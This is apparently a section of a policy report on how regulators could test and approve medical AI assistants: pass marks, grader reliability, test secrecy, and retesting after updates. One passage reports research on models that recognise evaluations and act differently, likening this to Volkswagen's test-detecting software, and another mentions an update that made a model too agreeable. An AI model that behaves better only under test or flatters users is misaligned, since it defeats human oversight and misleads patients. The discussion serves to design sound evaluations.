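Examiners can also shift the risk of bad luck from the patient to the maker by passing a product only if the lower end of the range of plausible accuracies is above the mark. To be 95% confident that true accuracy exceeds 90%, an examiner would require 134 correct answers out of 142, a score of 94.4%. The 88% product would then pass less than 1% of the time, but a product with a true accuracy of 94% would fail nearly half the time, even though it is good enough. With 1,000 items, the required score falls to about 91.6% and the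 94% product would almost always pass, which gives makers a reason to want a long exam.

*RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule with three possible verdicts. A system passes a test if the whole 95% range is on the right side of the threshold and fails if the whole range is on the wrong side. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the maker needs a larger test. RISED is designed for software that predicts a patient's risk from a table of data, not for chat assistants, but the verdicts would work for either. "Inconclusive" accurately describes a score of 91% on 142 items, and it would give a regulator an option besides approving or rejecting the product.

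RISED also requires a system to meet separate limits on how often its decisions change when the same facts are recorded differently, how much its accuracy varies between groups of patients, and how many patients change category when the hospital moves the cut-off for "high risk". The system must also work well enough in practice, including being fast enough. On records of 99,492 hospital stays by people with diabetes, a model easily met the first limit but failed the second and third. Its score for ranking patients by risk, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, differed between groups by 0.262, and the limit was 0.05. Moving the cut-off changed the category of up to 49% of patients, and the limit was 10%.

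The limits are less rigorous than the statistics used to check them, and a precise check doesn't make a limit right. Bellibatlu and colleagues call the limits starting values that users should recalibrate. The 10% limit looks especially severe, because their default test moves the cut-off from a 10% risk to a 90% risk, and few useful models would classify nearly everyone the same way across that range.

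Each extra gate also makes a good product more likely to fail by chance. If a product has a 95% chance of passing each of five gates, and the results are independent, it has only a 77% chance of passing them all. RISED adjusts its statistics for running eight tests at once. Each gate also needs enough items to keep weak products from passing by luck. With only 20 emergency items and a 90% minimum, an assistant that gets 80% of emergencies right would pass about one time in five.

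Exam length has the opposite effect on automatic fails. A rule that fails an assistant for any missed emergency becomes stricter with every emergency item added. An assistant that misses one emergency in a hundred has a 67% chance of getting through 40 emergency items without a miss, but only a 5% chance of getting through 300. To be 95% confident that a product misses fewer than 1% of emergencies, a regulator would need to test it on 299 independent emergency cases and see no misses.

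### The glucose monitor precedent

US device law already contains a pass mark with most of these parts, for continuous glucose monitors. These monitors use a sensor under the skin to estimate blood sugar every few minutes, and some send the reading straight to an insulin pump. The accuracy minimums mentioned earlier date from March 2018, when the FDA authorised Dexcom's G6. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) added them to the federal regulations as section 862.1355 of title 21.

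The table below lists the main accuracy requirements for adults and the G6's results as tabulated by Innolitics. Each row requires a minimum share of the sensor's readings to be close to a laboratory measurement taken at the same time. The regulation applies that minimum to the lower 95% confidence bound, not to the observed share itself.

| Sensor reading (mg/dL) | Must be within | Lower bound must exceed | G6 score | G6 lower bound |
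|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | 15 mg/dL | 85% | 88.5% | 85.4% |
| 70 to 180 | 15% | 70% | 74.1% | 71.4% |
| Above 180 | 15% | 80% | 85.5% | 82.8% |
| Below 70 | 40 mg/dL | 98% | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| 70 to 180 | 40% | 99% | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| Above 180 | 40% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Whole range | 20% | 87% | 89.5% | 88.2% |

The ranges work like domains, so good readings elsewhere can't make up for poor ones at low blood sugar, which can make a person collapse. The wider tolerances limit large errors more strictly than small ones, which is a form of weighting by severity. Two errors amount to automatic fails. The monitor may never read above 180 when the true value is below 70, because a pump could then give insulin to someone whose blood sugar is already too low. It also may never read below 70 when the true value is above 180. No more than 1% of readings may show blood sugar clearly rising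 when it is falling fast, or clearly falling when it is rising fast.

The FDA's regulation also requires the accuracy data to come from a clinical study whose participants represent the people who will use the monitor. A separate study must show that users can operate it safely and get the expected accuracy. Requiring both a numerical pass mark and a test with real users would make sense for health assistants too.

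The FDA probably set these minimums with Dexcom's results in view. It wrote them in the same decision that let the G6 onto the market, and in every row the G6's lower bound is less than three percentage points above the minimum. For low readings, the gap is only 0.4 points. If the first generative assistant takes the same route, its scores could become the pass mark for its competitors, whether or not those scores are good enough for patients. A regulator could avoid this by having clinicians take the exam, and by setting the limits on dangerous errors, before it sees any product's results.

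Glucose readings are much easier to score than health advice. Each reading is a single number, and a laboratory can measure the true value by a method traceable to an international reference, so the size and direction of an error are clear. Doctors also know roughly how errors of each size affect a patient. A sensor produces hundreds of readings a day from each person, although the statistics have to allow for correlation between readings from the same person.

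The right advice for a 61-year-old whose chest pain stopped six hours ago can't be measured in a laboratory, so examiners have to rely on a firm guideline recommendation or the agreement of several clinicians, and both can be wrong. Advice also has no natural unit of error. "See a doctor today" is one step below "call an ambulance" on a scale of urgency, but giving the first answer in place of the second could do no harm or could lead to a death. Examiners can therefore copy the structure of the glucose rule almost directly, but they can use its strict numbers only for items where clinicians agree on both the right answer and the danger of a wrong one. For a chest pain assistant, those are mainly the emergencies.

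## Who should write, guard and grade the test?

Passing a test means little if the answer key is wrong, the AI's developers have seen the questions or the grader favours one company's products. At present, AI developers do much of the writing, guarding and grading of tests themselves. OpenAI produced HealthBench, a widely used test of free-text health advice. The company had 262 physicians write 48,562 scoring criteria for 5,000 conversations, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a Chinese alternative. An OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, grades the answers. For the later HealthBench Professional, OpenAI kept 525 of 15,079 conversations with clinicians, *MDIA* (2026) reports.

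### Possible authors

None of the candidates combines clinical expertise, independence and speed. The table is a rough assessment.

| Candidate | Expertise | Independence | Cost and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Knows device law but employs few practising clinicians | No product to sell, though open to political pressure | Slow, and depends on a public budget |
| Guideline body, such as NICE | Knows what each recommendation means | Fairly high, though some panel members have ties to industry | Slow, because it would compete with guideline work |
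| Medical society | Deep knowledge of one specialty | Members may compete with the products | Cheap, because members volunteer, but slow |
| Independent examiner, such as the NBME | Skilled in writing and protecting questions, and recruits clinicians | High, if its fees don't depend on the results | Expensive to set up, and careful review takes time |
| Academic group | Varies widely | Often has ties to developers | Quick and cheap, but may not keep the test up to date |
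| Developer | Many staff and real conversations to draw on | Low, because its own products take the test | Quick and well funded |

Developers have the best source material, since few others have 15,079 real conversations with clinicians to start from. But a company that narrows them to 525 also decides which weaknesses the test will reveal, and its choices could favor its own models even if it doesn't cheat. The HealthBench Professional criteria are fairly sound, since Kaul and Khurshid found guideline support for most of the clinical ones. The points assigned to each criterion are harder to check. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival test generated from guidelines, objects that people set HealthBench's weights without a transparent reason for counting one element more than another.

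Many academic groups, the obvious alternative, have commercial ties. Google researchers led the study based on BMJ Best Practice, and Epstein's consultancy could profit from this kind of testing. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted part of HealthBench for Japan in *JHealthBench-L*, and half of them work for Ubie, a health technology company.

Dividing the work would be better. An independent examiner could write the cases, the guideline body could confirm the answers, and the regulator could own the exam and set the pass mark. The guideline body could also settle cases that its text handles badly, such as the man whose ECG is abnormal but whose pain stopped 20 hours ago. Developers could contribute anonymised conversations, provided somebody else chose which ones to use.

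Individual clinicians have conflicts of interest too. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, every physician declared any interest in the tested models, related products or organisations that write guidelines. Physicians with a direct conflict on a criterion took no part in the final decision on it. An official exam could easily adopt this rule.

### How the NBME makes a question

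The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) runs the US medical licensing exam jointly with the Federation of State Medical Boards. More than 350 health professionals serve on its test committees each year, according to NBME's *Item Co-Creation*. They get a small honorarium and some continuing education credit, which *Developing Test Content For the United States Medical Licensing Examination* describes as modest rewards for the effort.

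NBME's *Journey of an Item* (2026) describes how committee members write questions in their own area of expertise, staff edit them for consistency, and the committee meets to approve each one. NBME trains the writers, and the review may take several rounds (NBME, 2026). Approved questions then appear unscored in real exams so that statisticians can check how they perform. Only questions with good statistics are later scored, according to The Sheriff of Sodium's *Why does the USMLE use experimental items?* (2020), a post on a medical education blog. Review committees later decide whether each question stays in the pool (USMLE, 2021).

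An AI exam could copy the training, editing and committee review almost unchanged. The unscored trial is harder to copy because it needs many candidates. Examiners correlate success on each question with the overall score, because a question that strong candidates tend to get wrong may have a faulty answer key. With 1,000 candidates, the margin of error on a weak correlation is about 0.06. With the 28 models in AusClinBench, it would be nearly 0.4, which is too wide to separate good questions from bad ones. Examiners could instead try the questions on a few hundred clinicians, which would also provide human scores for setting the pass mark.

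Unexpected answers from models can still alert examiners to a problem. On rheumatic fever, 19 of 28 models contradicted AusClinBench's outdated key, which was a good reason to reread the source. But agreement among most models doesn't prove that their answer is right. On one billing question, Epstein found that eight of nine models gave the same answer, which contradicted the official rule.

### Keeping the cases secret

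Training a model on the test questions, known as contamination, can raise its scores considerably. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) cites a study of 51 models in which subtle changes to a set of programming problems cut scores by 39.4% on average. Outsiders can rarely find out whether a developer's training data included a particular test.

Cheating is harder to define on a guideline exam, because the guideline is public and a good health assistant ought to know it. A model should pass if it has memorised NICE's chest pain recommendations, but not if it has only memorised the case of the 61-year-old man and the broken ECG machine. An examiner can tell the two apart by changing the case. If the man's pain stopped 13 hours ago instead of about six, the correct answer becomes urgent same-day assessment, but a model that had only memorised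 the original would still send him to hospital as an emergency.

So only the cases can be secret, and keeping them secret gives limited protection, because any developer can use software to turn the same guideline into thousands of practice cases. Training on these is no more dishonest than a medical student using a question bank, and it may improve the product. But it may also teach the model habits that work only in exams, such as assuming that every detail in a message matters.

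Candidates for a medical licence sit the exam in a supervised test centre and can't take the questions with them. An examiner testing a hosted AI product has to send every question to the product maker's servers, and the questions often go on to the developer of the foundation model. Epstein discloses that all 112 held-out AusClinBench questions went to Anthropic through a subscription with no control over data collection, so Anthropic could train on them in future. For the other 25 models, Epstein used a setting that denies providers permission to collect data, but an examiner can't easily verify that they comply. The developer doesn't receive the answer key, but it could work out most of the answers from the guideline.

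Suppose an examiner has 10,000 cases and draws 1,000 at random for each sitting. A developer that kept the cases from one sitting and learned the answers would know about a tenth of the next exam. A product with a true accuracy of 88% would then score only about 89%. But the developer of a popular foundation model could see the questions sent to every product built on it. After five sittings it would have seen 41% of the 10,000 cases, and the same product would score about 93%, enough to clear a 90% pass mark.

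The safest remedy is to use each case once and then publish it, but 40 products a year would need 40,000 cases. Software could produce new variants by changing the times, ages and test results, and clinicians could check the new answers. The examiner could also run a sealed copy of the product on its own computers. That is simple for models that anyone can download, but the developer of a closed model would have to hand over the model, its most valuable asset, and a product that searches the web wouldn't work normally.

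For most products, the practical choice is probably to use variants and an enforceable promise to delete the questions. Single-use cases could be kept for medical emergencies, where a memorised answer could hide a fatal weakness. To allow later checks for contamination, Epstein also suggests putting a canary string, a unique run of characters, in the public questions and publishing a hash, a short code computed from the held-out questions. A model that can reproduce the canary string has probably trained on the public questions, and the hash would let others confirm that nobody had altered the held-out ones.

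### When a model recognises the test

A model that has never seen a question may still recognize that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which leading models, when asked, could distinguish transcripts of tests from those of real use well above chance. It also reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5% of the time. But Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested less often than Opus 4.5 (2.3% compared with 11.0%), so an examiner can't assume that a model that recognizes a test will mention it.

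*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of any of the six models it examined. The classifier scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper also describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model's output so often included statements that it was being tested.

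Recognising a test can change how a model behaves. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites an experiment in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it took covert actions. Models often behave more safely when they say that a situation looks like a test. That research concerns misconduct, though, and nobody seems to have measured whether a health assistant gives better advice when it recognises an exam.

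Tests of knowledge are probably the least affected, because a model that hasn't learned a threshold can't produce it by detecting that it is being tested. Tests of conduct are more vulnerable, since an assistant might refuse to reassure a test patient with crushing chest pain but reassure a real one who keeps asking. Written cases are also easy to recognise, because few real users give their age, the timing of the pain and the ECG result in one tidy message.

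A maker could also deliberately design an assistant to behave better when it recognizes a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected laboratory emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during those tests. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and researchers noticed the difference by driving them on ordinary roads. An examiner could similarly compare an assistant's exam answers with its replies to real messages about the same problems, perhaps collected during a shadow deployment. Once the product was on sale, testers could pose as ordinary users. A one-off exam that the maker knows about in advance would miss such differences.

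### Who grades the answers

The choice of grader matters mainly for free-text answers, and clinicians are the obvious people to grade them. If two clinicians each spent five minutes on every one of 1,000 answers, they would need about 170 hours in total. A maker could pay for that much grading for one product, but perhaps not for every version of it.

Clinicians also disagree when they grade answers. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 physician judgements of whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians, usually two per case, disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They disagreed on 25.8% when the criterion was about emergency referral, the most important part of a chest pain exam. Few of the physicians were consistently harsh or lenient, so replacing individual graders would do little to reduce disagreement.

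Question writers might reduce disagreement among physicians a little by adding missing facts and clarifying ambiguous wording. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a case lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. However, an exam also needs some incomplete cases to test whether the assistant asks for more information, and physicians disagreed most, at 30.0%, on the criteria about seeking context.

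AI graders are much cheaper, and some reports of their accuracy are encouraging. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), an AI grader agreed with trained annotators on 95.4% of 3,864 judgements. But agreement can be high for reasons other than accuracy. In *MAM-AI*, Ren (2026) tested five AI graders on 6,853 judgements that physicians had already made for HealthBench. The percentages below cover the cases where the physicians agreed.

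| Grader | Share of failed criteria it credited | Share of met criteria it rejected | Overall agreement with physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "met" | 100% | 0% | 85.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.4% | 3.7% | 88.7% |
| Nemotron-253B | 44.7% | 7.1% | 87.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.1% | 16.0% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 30.5% | 19.3% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 29.9% | 71.8% |

Three of the five AI graders did worse overall than a grader that approved everything. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest agreement with physicians, but it gave credit for more than half the criteria that physicians said the answer had failed. GPT-5 caught most of those failures but also rejected many good answers. Physicians judged that the answers met 77% of the criteria, and GPT-5's figure was nearly 19 percentage points lower. The same product could therefore pass or fail depending on the grader, so a regulator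 that sets a pass mark also has to specify the grader.

Newer graders seem to do better. Hisada and colleagues compared nine AI graders with verdicts that physicians had settled after reviewing their disagreements. The graders scored between 0.795 and 0.851 on a measure where 1 is perfect, while two physicians judging independently scored 0.756 against each other. The settled verdicts were a cleaner standard than one colleague's opinion, so the higher scores don't show that the AI graders were better than physicians. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which the best of five AI graders matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria, and it recommends checking a grader against physicians separately for each criterion.

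A good grader can't fix a badly written rubric. Suppose a criterion gives six points for mentioning "at least one of" three warning signs. An answer that names one gets all six points, but if the examiner splits the criterion into three worth two points each, the same answer gets two. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, split criteria like this in HealthBench Professional and regraded the same answers. On conversations with such criteria, scores fell by up to 15.9 points. After they split every bundled criterion, including those that required "all of" a list, six models' overall scores fell by 0.6 to 2.9 points and their ranking stayed the same. Drops of that size hardly matter if the test only ranks products, but they could change whether a product passes. Dixit and Hosseini point out that "at least one" may be what a physician intended, so clinicians have to decide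 which version is right.

Rubrics can also miss errors that nobody anticipated. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested whether rubrics could distinguish original answers from versions with invented facts added, and some altered answers scored the same as the originals. More criteria meant fewer ties, but on HealthBench the improvement levelled off. An exam should therefore let a clinician flag a dangerous statement even if no criterion covers it.

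### Independent graders and outside testers

The FDA's discussion paper expects the people who judge answers to be independent of both the company applying and the developer of the underlying model. These expectations "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM", according to a sentence from the paper quoted by Innolitics. The BMJ Best Practice study would not meet this standard, because a Gemini model graded Gemini answers. HealthBench's usual grader is an OpenAI model, so it would not meet the standard for a product built on an OpenAI model.

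An exam would therefore need graders from at least two developers, so that no company's products were graded only by its own model. Hisada and Ren both chose main graders that anyone can download. A regulator could run a downloaded model on its own computers and keep it unchanged for years, whereas a company can alter a hosted model at any time. Downloading a model doesn't remove the conflict of interest, however, because OpenAI made gpt-oss-120b, the grader that Ren chose. A company that knew which grader the exam used could also tune its product to score well with that grader, so clinicians should regrade a random sample of answers.

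According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is also asking whether qualified third parties could support benchmarking, maintain the test data, carry out parts of the assessment or judge the answers. The FDA already lets accredited outside organisations, paid by the maker, review some 510(k) applications, though the agency makes the final decision. If makers could choose their tester, they would tend to choose a lenient one. The regulator could prevent this by assigning the tester and charging every maker the same fee.

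### Whose patients are in the test

A test that is correct for one country can be unfair in another, even when it is translated well. Hisada and colleagues compared machine translations of 79 HealthBench conversations with versions that Japanese physicians had adapted. In one, a chest pain case originally in Brazilian Portuguese, Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number, and not to drive. Its answer scored 0.84 on the Japanese rubric but 0.51 on the translated one, which required Brazilian emergency numbers and deducted points for not suggesting aspirin. None of 54 answers from 18 models met the translated criterion about calling an ambulance, but 48 met the Japanese version.

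The grader changed its verdict on identical answers for 17.7% of the reworded criteria, compared with 7.3% when it marked unchanged criteria again. The models' average scores rose by only 0.027 and their ranking changed little, so a regulator that looked only at the totals could miss the problem. Graders may also vary by language. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, agreement was slightly lower in Chinese than in English. A product should pass in each language its maker wants to sell it in. Ren followed a similar rule when building an assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, and withdrew a version for English and Swahili because the safety tests had covered only English.

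Differences within a country are harder to measure because tests include few questions about each group. AusClinBench has 20 items on Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander health. Models scored 4.7 points higher on these than on other questions in the same domains, but the uncertainty ranged from 7.5 points lower to 15.2 points higher. A serious disadvantage could go undetected in a sample that small, so an examiner who wants to protect a group has to write many more cases about it. Who writes the questions may also affect coverage. *Imbalanced specialty representation of USMLE and NBME test writers* (Mahoney, Linkowski and colleagues, 2024) reported an uneven mix of specialties among the people who write the doctors' exam.

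### Appeals against a faulty question

Physicians make mistakes in answer keys even when many of them work on a test. More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected came from the original HealthBench rubrics. One rubric deducted eight points for desirable first-aid instructions. Another awarded seven points for stopping a medicine and also deducted ten for stopping it. A few such errors can change a result. Before Epstein corrected the rheumatic fever key, the overall verdict was undecided. One more wrong key among the top model's correct answers would have changed it to a finding that even that model fell short of a 95% standard.

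A maker that fails therefore needs a way to appeal, but it can't argue about a question it isn't allowed to see. The examiner could show it only the disputed questions, in confidence, and then retire them. A panel of clinicians who hadn't written the questions or worked for the maker would rule on the answers. If the panel changed an answer, the examiner should rescore every product that had answered the question, as Epstein did for all 28 models. Source records like those in AusClinBench would make most disputes quick to settle.

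Developers will appeal only against mistakes that lower their scores. A developer whose model got credit for the outdated answer on rheumatic fever would have had no reason to complain. Errors that raise scores put patients at more risk, because they can let an unsafe product pass. If the examiner published retired questions with their answer keys, doctors and patient groups could challenge mistakes too.

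## When must a product be tested again?

An assistant that passes the exam may be a different product a month later, because AI makers update their software often and other companies may change the parts they supply. Requiring a full test after every small change would discourage makers from fixing mistakes. A regulator therefore has to decide which changes require a new test, and it needs a way to find out when they happen.

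| What changes | Example for a chest pain assistant | Who would know |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | The supplier puts a newer model behind the same name | The supplier, and the maker only if someone tells it or its own tests show a difference |
| Instructions | The maker asks for shorter replies, and the assistant stops asking when the pain began | The maker, though it may not foresee the effect |
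| Search sources | A publisher reorganises its website, and the search tool starts finding an old guideline | Possibly nobody, until someone checks the answers |
| Safeguards | After complaints about needless ambulance advice, the maker relaxes the rule that triggers it | The maker |
| Users | An insurer offers an assistant tested on working-age adults to its pensioners | The insurer, and the maker if it looks at who is using the product |
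| Guideline | NICE changes the 12-hour limit in its emergency rule | Anyone who follows NICE |

Crowell & Moring add the user interface to the things that can change. If a redesign moves the advice to call an ambulance to the bottom of the screen, fewer people read it, even though the assistant's words stay the same. A rule that only required makers to report their own changes would miss the changes in several rows of this table, including the first.

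### Updates that make some answers worse

Exempting upgrades from retesting would be risky, even though newer models usually score higher than older ones. The invented figures below illustrate the risk.

| Items | Correct before the update | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 emergencies | 97 | 91 |
| 200 drug doses | 180 | 186 |
| 700 routine questions | 623 | 651 |
| All 1,000 | 900 (90.0%) | 928 (92.8%) |

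The total score rises by almost three points while the number of missed emergencies triples, so a repeat test needs the same separate minimums as the original exam.

Real models have changed unevenly in this way. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The later version was better at questions that required combining several facts, but its accuracy on USMLE-style questions fell from 86.6% to 82.4%. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model agreed with users too readily. The company later wrote that its routine evaluations had looked good, although some of its expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off. A test of medical knowledge wouldn't reveal this fault in a health assistant, which might agree with a man who insists that his chest pain is just stress.

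Both examples are old for this field, and neither involves a dedicated health assistant. Few studies seem to have tracked such an assistant through successive updates, so it is unclear how often an update makes some of its medical advice worse.

Examiners can detect such losses more easily if both versions answer the same cases, because they can then review each answer that changed. Suppose the update in the table broke eight emergency answers and fixed two. If it were equally likely to break an answer or fix one, a split at least that bad would occur about 5% of the time, so the statistics alone wouldn't establish that the update had made the product worse. But a clinician could read all eight broken answers in an hour and judge whether they were dangerous.

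### When device law requires a new submission

The FDA already has rules for changes to software, which it explains in FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017). A maker must submit a new 510(k) if a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or if it makes a major change to the intended use. The maker decides whether its change meets that test, and has to record its reasons if it concludes that no submission is necessary. The FDA suggests working through a few questions:

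- If the change only strengthens cybersecurity, or only restores the device to its cleared specification, a new submission is probably unnecessary.
- If the change creates or alters a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control, the maker probably needs one. The same is true if it needs a new control to prevent such harm.
- If the change could significantly affect how well the device does its clinical job, the maker probably needs one too.

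Improvements count as well, because the rule covers significant effects in either direction. FDA states that a change that could significantly affect safety needs a submission even if the maker's routine tests go well, so a good result on a repeat exam wouldn't excuse the maker from submitting. The maker also has to compare each new version with the one the agency last cleared, rather than the previous one, so it can't avoid a submission by making a series of small changes.

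Replacing the foundation model could alter any answer the assistant gives, and would very probably require a new 510(k) submission. The FDA aims to decide on these submissions within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker to respond. OpenAI launched its health feature in July 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger model, and Epstein had tested a GPT-6 model by October. A maker that filed for every new model could spend much of the year waiting for permission to use a model its supplier had already replaced.

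### Agreeing changes in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets a maker get certain changes authorised before it makes them. Covington notes that the first plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for them. The plans are optional. FDA officials described how they work in a webinar on the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), and for a chest pain assistant the steps might look like this:

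1. The maker describes each change it plans to make. It might propose to replace the chest pain text in its library whenever the American heart societies revise their guideline.
2. It writes a protocol for making and testing the change, covering its data, any retraining, the evaluation and the release. It might promise to run 400 chest pain cases, and to release the update only if the assistant gets 95% of the emergencies right.
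3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change separately and of all of them together, and explains how the tests keep the risks under control.
4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If it accepts both, the plan becomes part of the authorisation. If it still has objections to the plan, the maker can withdraw it and the FDA may authorise the device alone.
5. When the guideline changes, the maker checks that the plan lists this kind of change and runs the promised tests. If the assistant meets the criteria, the maker can release the new version, record what it did and tell users what has changed.
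6. If the plan doesn't list the change, or the assistant misses the criteria, the maker goes back to the ordinary rules. That will usually mean a new submission.

The officials gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan let the maker speed up detection as long as accuracy stayed above a set level. Retraining made the software 20% faster with equivalent accuracy, so the maker didn't need a new submission. But it needed one to use a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan hadn't mentioned doses.

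A plan of this kind suits updates to an assistant's library, since the maker can say exactly what it will replace and which cases will test the result. It suits a new foundation model much less well, because the FDA recommends that a plan cover a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify, and nobody can specify how a model that doesn't exist yet will differ from the current one. Hall Render sees the same problem, and also applies it to changes in prompts and search methods. The FDA could perhaps accept a promise to adopt a supplier's next model only after the assistant passes the whole benchmark again with it, but then the decision would depend almost entirely on the benchmark.

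The plans also have an odd effect on competitors. A company that uses the device as its predicate has to compare its own product with the version the FDA authorised, before any changes under the plan. If the first assistant has since improved from 88% to 95%, the new one still only has to match 88%.

### When the supplier makes the change

A change control plan requires the maker to test a change before releasing it. But if the supplier replaces the model on its own servers overnight, patients are using the new version before the maker has tested it.

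The FDA is asking how makers should detect and evaluate such changes. According to Arnold & Porter, the responses it is considering range from a note in the maker's internal records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. Prior authorisation would work only if the supplier kept the old model running in the meantime. Covington reports that the FDA mentions contracts and technical controls in its questions, and Hall Render advises companies to review their terms on update notices, audit rights and contingency planning. A large hospital company might get such terms, but a start-up with a few thousand users has little leverage over a supplier with hundreds of millions.

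The simplest technical control is to run the same cases every night. Innolitics asked the FDA in 2024 whether that would be enough to catch a supplier changing a model without notice. It probably would catch large changes, especially if the maker tracked how many answers changed as well as the score. Two identical runs of one model on AusClinBench differed on 2.8% of answers, so with 1,000 cases a similar model would change about 28 answers from one night to the next even without an update. A jump to 80 would be a strong sign that something had changed, even if the score stayed the same. The maker should use its own cases for the nightly runs so that they don't expose the secret exam to the supplier.

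Suppliers could also report changes directly to the FDA through the voluntary foundation model master files. Hall Render says these files could include the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failure modes, results for different groups of patients and commitments about updates. The update commitments would be the most useful for re-testing. If fifty assistants ran on one model, the FDA could learn from a single notice that all fifty needed checking.

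A file would not authorise the model for any medical use, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) points out, and each maker would still have to show that its own device was safe. The FDA acknowledges that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose" (quoted by Innolitics). It could give them more incentive by reviewing products faster when they use a model with an up-to-date file, because makers would then prefer those models.

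### Keeping the old model

Innolitics advises makers to negotiate version pinning, under which the supplier keeps serving the exact version the maker tested. Pinning also keeps clinical evidence relevant. The randomised trial at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya tested a tool running on GPT-4o, and its results apply less directly as the tool moves to other models.

But a product pinned to one model version misses improvements. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did markedly worse than Gemini 3.8 Flash in the BMJ Best Practice study. The two belong to different tiers, so age accounts for only part of the gap. Still, a clinic pinned to the weaker model would give its patients worse advice than it could.

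Suppliers also retire old models. In 2025 Anthropic's policy was to give customers at least 60 days' notice, which is less than the FDA's 90-day target for reviewing a replacement. A regulator that relied on pinning would need suppliers to keep medical versions running for longer, perhaps for a fee. A maker can avoid the problem by running a downloadable model on its own computers, though it then has to handle security and maintenance itself.

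Pinning the model also doesn't address the other items in the first table. A pinned model can still search an outdated library, be used by new kinds of people, or give advice that a guideline has since reversed.

### Checks between exams

According to Wilson Sonsini, the FDA is considering three forms of monitoring. In re-benchmarking, the maker reruns the benchmark on a fixed schedule and after triggers such as a new model, and compares the result with the thresholds set before sale. In sample review, independent clinicians read some of the assistant's real conversations. In drift monitoring, the maker watches for changes in its users, data or product components.

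Repeating the benchmark detects changes to the model or its instructions well, but it can't show that the product's users have changed, because the test patients stay the same. Law (2025) reports in *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* that the FDA regards static benchmarks as a useful baseline that was never designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions.

Clinicians who read real conversations can see those conditions, but a random sample contains few serious mistakes. Before releasing an update, a maker could use the clinicians' time better by running the new version on live messages, without showing users its answers, and giving clinicians the conversations where the old and new versions recommend different levels of urgency. If the versions differ on 2% of 10,000 messages, the clinicians have 200 conversations to read.

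Drift monitoring produces more false alarms. If the share of users whom the assistant tells to call an ambulance rises from 4% to 7% in a week, the product may have become too cautious, or a heatwave may be making more people ill. The alarm justifies reviewing conversations, but not suspending the product. A law-firm article on the legal site Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, suggests a similar approach for scan-reading software, combining automated alerts with periodic review by radiologists.

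The FDA also asks whether AI "supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. They could read every conversation, which clinicians can't. But if a supervisor is built on the same foundation model as the product, an update to that model could change both at once, and the supervisor could start missing the mistakes the product makes. The supervisor should therefore run on a different company's model.

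No regulator has yet matched tests to changes for health assistants. The following is one reasonable arrangement:

| Change | Test |
|---|---|
| New foundation model | Full exam on new cases before release |
| New instructions, safeguards or interface | Emergencies and any affected topics before release, and the full exam if many answers change |
| New search sources | Cases on the topics affected, including some with an outdated guideline planted in the library |
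| New group of users | Cases about that group, and some testing with real people from it |
| Revised guideline | New cases on the revised advice, by a deadline that reflects the danger |
| No known change | A small number of new cases every week |

### Trying again until it passes

More testing also creates more chances to pass by luck. On a 142-item exam with a 90% pass mark, a product whose true accuracy is 88% passes about one time in four. If the maker can try three times, with new questions each time, the chance of passing at least once is:

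1 − (1 − 0.26)³ = 0.59

So a product that should fail has nearly a 60% chance of reaching the market. The next table repeats the calculation for longer exams.

| Items in the exam | One attempt | Three attempts | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 142 | 26% | 60% | 95% |
| 400 | 12% | 33% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 8% | 24% |

The calculation assumes that the questions are new each time. If the examiner reused them, an unchanged product would get almost the same score again, but the maker could fix just the answers the product got wrong and learn little about the rest. New questions prevent this, but they must be as hard as the old ones. Examiners of doctors check this by repeating some questions from one version of an exam to the next. With software, the maker is most likely to have seen those repeated questions.

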